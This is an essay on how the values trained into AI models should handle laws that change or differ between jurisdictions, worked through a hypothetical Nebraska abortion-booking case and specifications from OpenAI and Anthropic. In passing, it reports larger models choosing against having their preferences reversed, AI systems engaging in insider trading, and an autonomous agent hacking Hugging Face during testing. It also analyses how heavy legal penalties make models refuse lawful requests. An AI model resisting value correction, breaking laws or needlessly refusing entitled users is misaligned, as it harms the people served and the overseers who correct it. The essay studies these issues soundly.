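# Revising the values built into AI models when laws change and differ between countries

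## Installed values and the places where law enters a model

AI companies train language models towards chosen values, some of which encode what a law required at one time in one place. But laws change, and they differ between jurisdictions, meaning territories or authorities with their own law, such as a country, a US state or the European Union. A model's installed values are the preferences and dispositions built into it by training, as opposed to the instructions someone gives it at the time of use. Few researchers have framed the question as what should happen to installed values when the law behind them changes, so most of the evidence comes from work on related problems.

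Nebraska supplies a simple case. On Monday 22 May 2023, Governor Jim Pillen signed LB574, which banned most abortions after 12 weeks of gestational age. The previous limit was 22 weeks, measured the same way, according to News From The States' *Nebraska Gov. Jim Pillen signs abortion, gender care restrictions into law*. The new limit took effect on Tuesday, as the Lexington Clipper-Herald (2023) reported. Suppose, hypothetically, that a receptionist at an Omaha clinic asks the AI model that runs its diary to book a same-day abortion for a patient who is 15 weeks pregnant. The bill has exceptions for sexual assault, incest and medical emergencies, according to Mizelle and Forrest (2023), in *Nebraska governor signs bill that bans most abortions at 12 weeks*, but none of them applies. If the receptionist made this request on Monday, the model would be helping to arrange a lawful procedure,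 but by Tuesday the procedure would be unlawful.

The Nebraska Governor's Office announced in *Governor Pillen Signs LB574 Into Law, Abortion Ban Takes Effect Immediately* that the ban was in force at once, while Mizelle and Forrest wrote that it took effect the day after signing. A developer who wanted the model to switch to the new law on the right day would first have to determine which date is correct.

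LB574 regulates abortion, and the model is involved only as a helper. Other laws regulate the AI system itself. Nevada's AB 406 bans offering AI systems designed to provide therapy or other professional mental healthcare, and claiming that an AI system can provide it, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). It took effect on 1 July 2025. The long title of the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) includes restrictions on "the marketing and programming of artificial intelligence systems", which comes close to regulating what a developer may train.

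What would have to change in the clinic's model between Monday and Tuesday depends on where the old rule sits.

### The layers of a deployed model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which normally stay fixed while people use the model. Training begins with pre-training on a large body of text, from which the model learns language and most of its factual knowledge, including any statutes and court judgments in the text. Post-training then shapes the model's conduct and preferences, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example requests with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In preference optimisation, the developer supplies pairs of answers, one marked as better, and trains the model to produce answers more like the better one.

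A model's value target is the description of preferences or conduct that its developer trains it to match. Developers often write much of this description down in a model specification, which some of them call a constitution. The specification is separate from the model's weights, and post-training carries its content into them, so editing the document does not by itself change a model trained on an earlier version. Some systems are a partial exception because they also retrieve the specification and reason over it before they answer, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*.

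The remaining layers are outside the weights. A system prompt is text that the developer, or the business using the model, places ahead of every user's request. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs. Tools let the model look up information, for instance in a legal database, or take actions. Kolt and colleagues list all these layers as places where developers could build law into a system. Their list is mostly a proposal, although they note that some published specifications already require legal compliance. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of how Nebraska's old limit might look in each place.

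| Layer | In the weights? | How the 22-week limit might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Yes | Statutes and news reports that give the limit as 22 weeks |
| Post-training | Yes | Example answers that book at 15 weeks and decline at 23 |
| Model specification | No, but post-training carries it in | A sentence on which abortion requests to refuse |
| System prompt | No | A line in the clinic's own instructions |
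| Input and output filters | No (a filter may have weights of its own) | A check that blocks bookings past 22 weeks |
| Tools | No | A look-up of the state's current statute |

The clinic can change a gestational limit in the system prompt by editing one line, but if the developer taught the model that limit through post-training, someone has to retrain the model or override the learned behavior from outside. The layers differ considerably in how quickly and cheaply they can be changed, and an outside override may not always work. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) ranks values by how deep an intervention is needed to change them, from prompting down to pre-training. It reports that the values of power and tradition are hard to change by prompting in Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, two families of openly available models. This result may not apply to a gestational limit, which is a narrow rule rather than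 a broad trait.

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, seems to shape a model's values more than preference optimisation does. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions over the course of training, on 11 topics that included abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as support, neutral or oppose. Supervised fine-tuning set these stances quickly. In one run, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Preference optimisation on a standard dataset changed the stances less. None of the three methods tried moved any stance on abortion by more than 13 points, though one moved support on climate change by 27.

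Bhatia and colleagues suggest that general-purpose preference datasets teach a model little about values because the better and the worse answer mostly take the same position. When they built pairs that took opposite positions, preference optimisation did change the model's stances. A developer revising a value therefore needs training data that sets the old position against the new one, which a general-purpose dataset probably will not do.

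### Measuring preferences as utilities

Checking whether a revision worked requires a way to measure what a model prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a method from economics in *Utility Engineering*. They gave a model two short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times and in both orders. Some models, when nearly indifferent, keep answering "A" whatever it stands for, and averaging over the two orders turns those answers into an even split.

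From the resulting percentages they computed utilities. A utility is a number assigned to each outcome so that a model's choices can be summarised as preferring higher numbers; it implies nothing about feelings. In their version, a Thurstonian model, the utility of an outcome *o* varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(*o*) and variance σ²(*o*). Write *d* for the gap between the two means, μ(*x*) − μ(*y*), and *s*² for the sum of the two variances. The model then picks *x* over *y* with probability

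$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a wide gap between the means makes the choice nearly certain, while large variances bring the odds closer to even. If the mean for *x* is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model picks *x* about 84% of the time. Fitting finds the μ and σ² values that best reproduce the recorded choices, and a better fit means the choices look more like a single ranking.

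Across 500 outcomes and 23 models, larger models fitted better, and in the largest fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, *z* over *x*). GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same when the questions came in Arabic, Chinese, French and other languages, so the language of a question did not stand in for the user's country. Larger models were also more likely to choose against futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values, but the trend is a concern for anyone who expects to revise those values repeatedly as laws change.

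### Utility control and the citizen assembly

Utility control means training a model so that its measured utilities match those of a chosen person, group or rule. Mazeika and colleagues chose a citizen assembly, a body of ordinary people selected by lot, and simulated it with a model instead of convening actual citizens. Each of their 12,746 questions paired two of 373 outcomes. For every question, they drew six profiles from US census survey data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state of residence, and randomly made each profile a Democrat or a Republican. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then voted as each of the six.

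The share of votes for the first outcome became the training target *p*, and fine-tuning minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-p\log P_\theta(o_1\mid q)-(1-p)\log P_\theta(o_2\mid q)\big]$$

where *q* is the question, *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the two answers, and *P*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model gives to each. The loss is lowest when the model picks the first outcome with probability *p*. A four-to-two vote therefore trains it to pick that outcome two-thirds of the time, and the model learns how divided the assembly was as well as which side won. A second term penalised changes in the model's internal activity on ordinary text, to protect its general abilities.

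Fine-tuning raised the agreement of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on 2,550 held-out questions, removing roughly two-thirds of the disagreement. The held-out questions were new pairs, but they came from the same pool of 373 outcomes as the training pairs, which works out to about 55 training pairs per outcome. The result is therefore good evidence that the model could place familiar outcomes in new comparisons, but weaker evidence about outcomes absent from training, such as a statute passed next year. However, Mazeika and colleagues also report visibly less political bias on US policy proposals, which they take as a sign of wider generalisation.

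The experiment moved the model toward its target once. It did not test the harder part of legal change, which is training the same model again after the target moves, as a developer must when a legislature amends a rule twice in five years. The target was American throughout, including the two parties, and it contained opinions but no legal rules, so the result does not show how well the method would install a statute. No repeat with a moved target or a target outside the United States appears to have come out by October 2026.

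*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual training, describes the usual practice as aligning a model once on fixed preference data, which becomes impractical when regulations or cultural norms call for targeted corrections. *LifeAlign* (2025) makes the same criticism and proposes a method for repeated updating. However, *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that testing a model's outputs cannot guarantee that it will stay aligned after the next change to its weights.

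### What the 2026 follow-ups found

Later researchers have mostly criticized the measurement. The Thurstonian model treats every inconsistency as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested that assumption and found significantly more cycles than noise would produce, in every combination of model and dataset it examined. If that holds up, a single number per outcome is too simple a summary, and a developer who matches those numbers could still miss part of the pattern of preferences. The finding is in some tension with the very low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering*, although the two papers used different outcomes and models.

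A more serious difficulty for utility control is that measured preferences may not affect anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that the preferences were coherent. Across seven models, fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the same models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. The outcome ranked high in the model's own utilities in some cases and low in others. Judges who could not see the outcome preferred the high-utility piece 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is indistinguishable from chance. The method could detect better work, since pieces written after a simple instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

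This is strong evidence that preferences don't affect conduct through effort, but they may affect it in other ways. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which preferences were consistent with advice on donations and with patterns of refusal, and refusal is what matters most in the Omaha clinic. *Utility Engineering* reports that, on open-ended questions, the small Llama model gave its own highest-utility answer 36.6% of the time before utility control and 30.0% after. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this behaviour mostly survived the training, but the model didn't show it in most cases even before the training.

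Other methods can also shift a model's leanings. *Where Paths Split* (2026) describes a control with an adjustable weight that moved one Llama model from 62% utilitarian answers on moral questions up to 84% or down to 20%, though the control was more accurate on some models than others. Being able to adjust a model in both directions is attractive if a change in the law may later be reversed, but nobody has shown that this method works for something as specific as a gestational limit.

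### Knowledge, conduct and preference

A legal change can affect what a model knows about the law, what it will do, and what it prefers. Three hypothetical versions of the clinic's model can show how each might change without the others.

In the first case, the developer connects the model to a database of current statutes on Tuesday morning. The model now answers 12 weeks when asked for Nebraska's limit. But its training to complete bookings is unchanged, so it books the 15-week appointment when the receptionist asks.

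In the second case, the clinic installs a filter that blocks any booking past 12 weeks. The system no longer makes the appointment, but the model behind the filter still gives the limit as 22 weeks when asked. Its forced choices are also the same as on Monday.

In the third, the developer applies utility control, training the model on questions that ask it to choose between a Nebraska with a 12-week limit and one with a 22-week limit, until it reliably picks the first. This training adjusts the probability of answering "A" or "B". It does not necessarily teach the model that the law has changed, or when, and it may leave the booking habit unchanged.

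The research gives some support for distinguishing between a model's knowledge, preferences and conduct. Bhatia and colleagues had to remove purely factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is, from their test set before they could measure stances on immigration. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks, models' conduct differed from their preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which points out that the forced-choice method records stated preferences, cites further work in which models' behaviour often departed from the values they reported. Knowledge and conduct also seem to differ, since Kolt and colleagues mention AI systems that have engaged in insider trading, which the text used to train models almost certainly describes as illegal.

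LB574 regulates only conduct. A Nebraska doctor may obey it and think it wrong, and the clinic's model could in principle do the equivalent, provided the limit is stored in the model or in a system outside it. The model's preferences are more likely to matter in cases the law doesn't clearly settle. The bill makes an exception for medical emergencies but, as Mizelle and Forrest noted, does not define the term. Suppose the patient at 15 weeks has a worsening condition and the receptionist asks whether to book her in. Looking up the law would not settle the question, and a filter set to 12 weeks would block the request whether or not it was an emergency. If the model answers, its answer will depend on dispositions that training installed.

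## Storing a rule's content or referring to current law

The first of the clinic's hypothetical models could look up the new 12-week limit, but it booked the 15-week appointment because its value target did not tie its conduct to the law. A developer can make that connection in two ways.

A rule-content target states the substance of a particular legal rule as it stood when someone wrote the target, for example "do not book an abortion after 22 weeks". A law-reference target requires the model to respect whatever law currently applies, without stating its content, for example "do not book a procedure that state law forbids". If a legislature changes the rule and the developer does nothing, the rule-content target still requires the old conduct, while the law-reference target requires the new conduct from the day the change applies. The model still has to find out about the change and act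 on it.

Some prohibitions belong to neither type. A developer may train a model to refuse to help with biological weapons because they are dangerous, and would presumably keep that refusal even if every country repealed its laws against them.

### What developers have written about applicable law

OpenAI's Model Spec has referred to the law since its first version in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a rule headed "Comply with applicable laws" told the model not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". The rule names no statute, so it refers to current law instead of storing the law's content. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the law does not require this, at least in the United States. OpenAI later narrowed the rule. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that, under the February 2025 version,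 the model should not actively do things that violate the law.

Under the 2024 wording, a model that books the Omaha clinic's 15-week appointment on Tuesday facilitates an unlawful procedure, so it should decline. Under the 2025 wording, the answer depends on whether the booking itself breaks the law. If the statute places its duty only on the doctor who performs the procedure, the model could arguably make the booking. A developer whose rule refers to current law therefore still has to decide whether the rule covers only the model's own violations or also help with other people's, and that decision does not update when a legislature amends the law.

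The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* both refers to law and states rules of its own. Its root-level instructions rank highest, and no later message can override them. OpenAI describes most of them as prohibitions and says one of their purposes is that models should not "violate laws". A separate list of red lines names specific wrongs, including genocide, torture, forced labour, child abuse and mass surveillance. Most of these are crimes in many countries, but the list would still forbid them if a country made them legal. Mass surveillance is the most likely to cause trouble, because governments sometimes authorise it by statute. A model whose only rule was to follow current law would help with authorised surveillance, but the red line forbids it.

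OpenAI can also set or change rules at the system level, which is below the root level, through messages it places in a conversation. This gives a developer a reason to keep references to current law separate from the content of particular laws. "Do not violate laws" can stay at the root level indefinitely, because it never needs amending. The content of a particular statute fits better at the system level, where OpenAI could withdraw it after a repeal by changing a message. If the same rule were at the root level, OpenAI would have to edit the Spec and probably retrain the model.

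The October 2025 edition also allows for local rules. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localisation may not override anything above the lowest level of the Spec, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI says it will be open about significant adaptations to local laws, especially where they could affect fundamental human rights. ChatGPT can therefore contain one country's specific legal rules, even though the general rule only refers to law.

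A company's wish to stay out of court differs from both targets. The Spec aims to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm, but OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this part of the document is not a direct instruction to the model. The distinction is useful because a model that tried to minimise its developer's legal risk would follow enforcement rather than law. It might ignore a statute that nobody enforces, or refuse something lawful that attracts lawsuits.

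OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update in December 2025 about teenage users and another in August 2026 about teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities. Neither entry gives a change in the law as a reason. The newest version came out on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it is reorganised around underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it "philosophically and practically similar" to its predecessor, which suggests that the general approach to law has not changed much. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

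Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution in January 2026. It moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, but keeps some hard constraints, including a ban on helping with bioweapons. With fewer fixed rules, the document should contain less legal content that can go out of date. The training data can still go out of date, because Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training examples and to rank responses, and each example that depends on what is legal has to assume a particular state of the law.

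An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) regretted an omission in the constitution, given Claude's global reach, and pointed to growing interest in international human rights standards for AI. A target that referred to such standards would not depend on any one legislature. The same comment notes that in March 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic set that limit itself, so a change in surveillance law would not necessarily change it.

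### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gains 2 for helping with a request, loses 10 if helping breaks the law, and scores 0 for declining. The legislature has just repealed a ban on such help.

A rule-content target that includes the old ban applies the penalty regardless, so helping scores 2 − 10 = −8 and the model declines. With a law-reference target, the penalty depends on *p*, the probability the model gives to the act being illegal:

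$$U(\text{help}) = 2 - 10p$$

The model helps only when *p* is below 0.2. It helps when *p* is 0.1, because helping scores 1, and declines when *p* is 0.9, because helping scores −7.

| Situation | *p* | Rule-content target | Law-reference target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in force, model knows | 0.9 | −8, declines correctly | −7, declines correctly |
| Ban in force, a user has misled the model | 0.1 | −8, declines correctly | 1, helps unlawfully |
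| Ban repealed, model has not heard | 0.9 | −8, declines needlessly | −7, declines needlessly |
| Ban repealed, model knows | 0.1 | −8, declines needlessly | 1, helps correctly |

The law-reference target does better only when the law has changed and the model's information reflects the change. It does worse when the law is the same but someone's false claim leads the model to act as if it had changed. The better target therefore depends on how often the rule changes, how good the model's information is, and how many users have a reason to lie about the law.

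The same arithmetic applies when a legislature adds a restriction, as Nebraska did with LB574. A model trained on the old limit would score the 15-week booking at 2. A model with a law-reference target but no information about LB574 might put *p* at 0.05 and score the booking at 1.5. Both models would wrongly make the appointment.

A larger penalty for breaking the law protects against real offences but makes the model slow to accept a repeal. If helping is worth *b* and breaking the law carries a penalty of *c*, the model helps when *p*, the probability that the act is illegal, is below *b*/*c*. With *b* at 2, raising the penalty from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold from 20% to 2%. The model would then have to be more than 98% sure that an act is lawful before helping.

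### Law-following AI and legal alignment

Legal scholars have proposed that AI refer to current law on a much larger scale than a single line in a specification would require. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They define an AI agent as a system that can do computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert. Such an agent would serve the people it works for but refuse to break the law for them.

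O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about what they call AI henchmen, agents that might carry out unlawful orders more readily than human officials would. They don't object to the alternative of holding the people behind an agent liable for what it does, but they think liability is a weak safeguard in government, where immunity rules often protect both officials and the state.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast their proposal with older scholarship, which mostly imagined programmers translating a small, fixed set of legal rules into computer code. Critics of that approach pointed out that statutes, unlike code, are open to interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that frontier models can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language "with some reliability", so nobody has to translate them into code. A modern specification that states a rule's content also avoids the translation problem,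 since developers write it in plain English. But the rule is still fixed, so someone has to notice when the law behind it changes.

A target that refers to current law also has to specify which legal duties the model should treat as its own. O'Keefe and colleagues note that current law addresses its commands to human beings. Strictly speaking, a model therefore cannot violate a statute, and "do not violate laws" needs further explanation. They propose changing the law so that it places duties directly on AI agents and requires developers to design agents that fulfil them.

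Kolt and colleagues describe another option that needs no new legislation, in which the model follows the rules that would apply if it were human. They find some support for this in recent Californian and New York statutes on frontier AI, which mention the risk of a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. However, many offences depend on intent, and Kolt and colleagues accept that such human-centred concepts may not suit AI systems.

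They call the wider field legal alignment. Compliance with the content of law is one part of it, alongside the use of legal methods of interpretation and of legal concepts as a model for trust and cooperation. They call it a "lower bound" and say it should complement other approaches to alignment. Their survey lists several choices developers would have to make, including which areas of law to cover and how much assurance of compliance to require, from a probability to a formal guarantee. The 20% threshold in the worked example is a crude way to set that level of assurance.

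### Whether a reference to law keeps itself current

The attraction of these proposals for a developer facing legal change is that the model might keep up with legislatures by itself. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to be able to find the applicable laws, reason about them, track relevant changes, and consult lawyers in hard cases. For this to spare the developer from retraining, five premises have to hold:

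1. Training has given the model a disposition to follow current law, as opposed to the rules in force during training.
2. The model knows what the law is now.
3. It can interpret that law.
4. It can tell which jurisdiction's law applies.
5. False claims about the law do not mislead it.

During training, a target that stores a rule's content and one that refers to current law usually reward the same answers, because the stored content matches the law at that time. Suppose the clinic's developer had trained its model in early 2023 on thousands of examples in which the assistant booked appointments at 15 weeks and declined them at 23. These examples fit "follow Nebraska law" and "decline after 22 weeks" equally well, so the developer could write a target that refers to the law and still end up with a model that had learned the old limit.

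A likely remedy is to include examples where the same request gets different answers under different laws. The model might see the 15-week request once with a 22-week statute and once with a 12-week statute. Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of opposed answers that worked in a similar way, but those pairs covered political stances, so the remedy still needs to be tested on legal rules.

#### Knowing the current law

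O'Keefe and colleagues rely on search tools, which can give a model access to statutes and case law as they change. Kolt and colleagues suggest a regularly updated legal knowledge base for each jurisdiction, which the model can query while it works. Both ideas seem practical, but someone still has to keep the database up to date. In the Nebraska case, that person would also have had to settle the disputed start date.

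The model also has to look up the current law. In the worked example, a perfectly reliable look-up helps most when the model is at the threshold, with *p* at 0.2, where helping and declining both score 0. After a look-up, the model would help in the 80% of cases where the act is lawful and decline in the rest, for an average score of 1.6. With *p* at 0.9, it would find the act lawful only 10% of the time, so the look-up adds just 0.2. A model that is confident in an old ban therefore has little reason to check it, and even a short delay could lead it to skip the check and keep refusing long after the repeal. A developer could avoid this by requiring a look-up whenever legality matters, however sure the model is.

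#### Interpreting it

O'Keefe and colleagues describe the AI agents available when they wrote as brittle and unreliable in various respects, and say their proposal is mainly about more capable ones. Models have improved quickly since then, so that description may be somewhat out of date. Better reasoning would still leave some questions of interpretation open, because lawyers disagree about the right method.

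Kolt and colleagues treat the choice of interpretive method as a design decision. A textualist keeps to the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, while a purposivist asks what the statute is for. LB574's definition of a medical emergency includes a condition where delay would create a serious risk of substantial and irreversible physical impairment. Suppose the patient at 15 weeks has a condition that is getting worse but is not yet dangerous. Even with the same current law available to both, a textualist model might treat the risk as not serious enough today, while a purposivist model might apply the exception because it exists to prevent this kind of harm, and book her in.

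Specifications can also be ambiguous. Kolt and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues (2025) on ambiguity in written principles, including those Anthropic has used to train its models, and suggest that methods of statutory interpretation could help. OpenAI's change from "facilitate" to "violate" shows how much can depend on a single word. With a law-reference target, both the statute and the developer's instruction to follow it can therefore be ambiguous.

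Legal reasoning sometimes also requires moral judgment. Kolt and colleagues write that AI systems cannot yet exercise this judgment effectively, whether reasoning from earlier cases or applying principles such as justice and fairness, but they expect improvement. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest consulting a lawyer, which seems reasonable for a difficult case in a government department but is less practical for a receptionist with a patient waiting on the phone.

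#### Telling which law applies

A model could apply the law of the place where it, its servers, its developer, its user or the people its actions affect are located, and Kolt and colleagues accept that these laws can differ. They suggest using location data and contracts to choose between them, or writing the rules for choosing into the system prompt. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the final say. The question of which law applies barely arises for the Omaha clinic, because everyone involved is in Nebraska. But if a telemedicine service has patients in several states, a model that knows every statute could still apply the wrong one.

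#### Resisting false claims

Anyone who wants help with an unlawful act has a reason to say it is lawful. OpenAI's October 2025 edition tells models not to let users' messages influence how they interpret higher-level principles. This would cover a user who argues that "violate laws" does not mean what it appears to mean. But a user who says the legislature repealed a ban last week disputes a fact, not the meaning of the principle. The August 2026 revision seems more relevant to this case, since OpenAI says it clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

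The worked example shows how much evidence a model should require before helping. Suppose it starts at *p* = 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that the act is illegal. It should help only if the odds are better than 4 to 1 that the act is legal. The new evidence must therefore be more than 36 times as likely if the ban is gone as if it is still in force.

A user's claim that a law was repealed probably falls well short of this. If half of users would mention a real repeal and a tenth would claim one when there was none, the claim is only five times as likely when the repeal happened as when it didn't. That lowers *p* to 0.64, and the model still declines. If an official database reports a real repeal 98% of the time and a false one 1% of the time, its report of a repeal lowers *p* to 0.08, and the model helps.

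With a penalty of 100, the evidence would have to be more than 441 times as likely, and even the database would not be enough. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to have "a strong motivation to obey the law". If that motivation works like a large penalty, it will also make agents slower to accept that a law is no longer in force. The extra refusals may be acceptable in government, where O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about abuse, but in a clinic they could mean turning away patients who are entitled to care.

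The problem is harder when the person giving false information runs the system. The October 2025 Spec ranks a business's instructions above a user's, and an organisation that deploys an agent may also choose its legal database. An official who wants unlawful surveillance could falsely state in the system prompt that a court has approved it. O'Keefe and colleagues fear this situation most, and knowledge of the law would not help the agent if all of that knowledge came from the official. In such a setting, a law-reference target needs a source of law that the agent's operators cannot edit.

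### Testing whether models comply

A model that can explain a statute will not necessarily obey it. Kolt and colleagues list how to evaluate legal compliance in real-world settings as one of the field's open questions, and say it will be critical to test whether systems can identify the right jurisdiction.

Researchers have also built tests of whether models follow their developers' own specifications. *SpecEval* (2025) measures how well models from different companies conform to such documents. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, which measure how closely its models follow the Model Spec across the full range of the Spec's goals. Because the Spec contains a rule about law, such tests can include legal questions. But following a specification is different from complying with a statute, and a score on one would be weak evidence about the other.

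Any test of legal compliance also needs an up-to-date answer key. If the key reflects last year's law, a model that has correctly responded to a repeal will lose marks, and one that has not will gain them. While the law stays the same, even a correct key cannot distinguish a model that refers to current law from one that has memorised it. To tell them apart, a test has to change the law between two otherwise identical questions.

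A test should observe what a model does as well as what it says about legality. CNA's report on the new Spec mentions OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Breaking into another company's computers has been a crime in most countries for decades, so outdated legal knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The agent may not have had the same training or safeguards as a released product, but the case suggests that a model can fail to follow a law that is old, clear and easy to find.

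## Whether a change in the law should change a model's values

If developers could solve these practical problems, a target that refers to current law would update a model's values whenever legislatures changed the law. It is less clear that developers should want this. The main argument in favour is that law is a more legitimate source of values than a document written by a company, because accountable institutions make it, and that law settles disagreements that argument alone leaves open. On this view, the value target should change when the law does.

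O'Keefe and colleagues give the fullest defence of the first step. They begin with a case where the developer chose the values. In early 2024, the Gemini image generator, which Google had tuned to show a wider range of people, drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. It also refused to make pictures of a white couple, though it would depict couples of other races. Critics concluded that AI products reflected the liberal views of the companies' staff, and O'Keefe and colleagues think research on models' political leanings supports this. A model that simply obeyed its user would not solve the problem, since some users want to do harm. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore turn to law, which they think is a stricter constraint than obedience and a more legitimate one than the developer's own values.

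They argue that in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, because elected representatives pass it and independent courts review it. It is also easier to work with than ethics, because people largely agree on where to find the law and courts can settle disputes about what a rule means. Kolt and colleagues add that legal institutions often have to give reasons for their decisions, while developers make most alignment choices out of public view.

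Neither paper says that law should be the only constraint on AI, and O'Keefe and colleagues expressly leave room for AI agents to do their own moral reasoning. Their argument is mainly about what agents do. Abortion in the United States is a good test of whether it also covers what a model prefers, or what it says about right and wrong.

### Dobbs and public opinion

On 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled the precedents that had protected abortion since 1973 and returned the power to regulate it to "the people and their elected representatives". Thirty days later, seven states had banned abortion completely and four had banned it from six weeks of pregnancy, according to the Guttmacher Institute's *One Month Post-Roe*. The number of clinics offering abortions in those 11 states fell from 71 to 28. *100 Days Post-Roe* (Kirstein,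 Dreweke and colleagues, 2022) reported that after 100 days, 66 of the 79 clinics in 15 states had stopped offering abortions.

Public opinion changed much less. *Public Opinion on Abortion* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the share of US adults who say abortion should be legal in all or most cases. Gallup (2026) asks each May whether abortion is morally acceptable, "regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal".

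| Date | Legal in all or most cases (Mitchell) | Morally acceptable (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 59% | 47% |
| Spring 2022, before the ruling | 61% | 52% |
| Summer 2022 | 62% | no poll |
| 2023 | 62% | 52% |
| 2024 | 63% | 54% |
| 2025 | no poll | 49% |
| 2026 | 60% | 49% |

Support for legal abortion rose by one point from before the ruling to after it, while the law in 11 states became more restrictive. The result on the moral question was the same in May 2022 and May 2023. It had risen from 47% to 52% before the ruling, although some people may have been reacting to the draft opinion that leaked in May 2022. The later drop to 49% could easily be noise, since Gallup puts the margin of error on its 2026 moral questions at plus or minus five points.

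These are national figures, and opinion may have shifted more in the states that banned abortion. Mitchell gives state results only for 2023–24, so there are no earlier ones for comparison. The state results do show that law and public opinion can differ widely. In Texas, which had a total ban, 56% said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 42% said it should be illegal. Arkansas was the only state where clearly more people wanted it illegal than legal.

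In Mazeika and colleagues' citizen-assembly experiment, the training target *p* was the share of votes for an outcome. If a developer had taken *p* for "abortion is legal in most cases" from the national surveys, it would have risen from 0.61 to 0.62 in the summer of 2022. If the developer had instead set *p* by Missouri's law, at 1 for legal and 0 for banned, it would have fallen from 1 to 0 within a month, in a state where 55% wanted abortion legal.

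### How well the argument holds up

#### Is the law more legitimate?

The Catholic News Agency reported that five justices joined the opinion in *Dobbs*, while Chief Justice Roberts argued for a narrower ruling. The dissenters wrote that the Court had reached its decision only "because the composition of this Court has changed", as quoted in the National Women's Law Center's *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. This process doesn't look much like the one O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind. They cite the idea that a legislature made up of several bodies with separate electorates passes only laws with wide support, which describes Congress but not a court or Nebraska's single-chamber legislature.

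The reply is that the argument only compares law with the alternative, a company's specification, which is not subject to elections or judicial review and which the people it affects cannot amend. Bad or unpopular laws can at least be fought. Ohio had a six-week abortion ban in July 2022, and in November 2023 its voters added a right to abortion to the state constitution. This reply seems good for now, but it may weaken. Kolt and colleagues point out that the actors a law is meant to control sometimes end up shaping it, and that AI systems may come to draft legislation and judicial opinions. If models write much of the law that guides them, the law will no longer be an independent check on them.

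#### Does law settle disagreement?

A change in the law doesn't settle what people think. The Pew Research Center found that the gap between the two main parties on abortion grew from 24 points in 2007 to 48 in 2026. For most of that time a single national precedent was in force, so neither keeping the law stable nor changing it brought people together. Some opponents of abortion draw a similar conclusion. Schultz (2026), in *Majority of Americans Support Abortion, Pew Finds. Many Remain Persuadable*, wrote that legal shifts can't replace the work of changing minds.

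People who disagree about abortion still need shared rules of conduct, such as whether a clinic may open, and a statute can provide them. But a developer who wants a model to have the right moral view of abortion can't learn from a statute which view that is.

#### Should the target follow?

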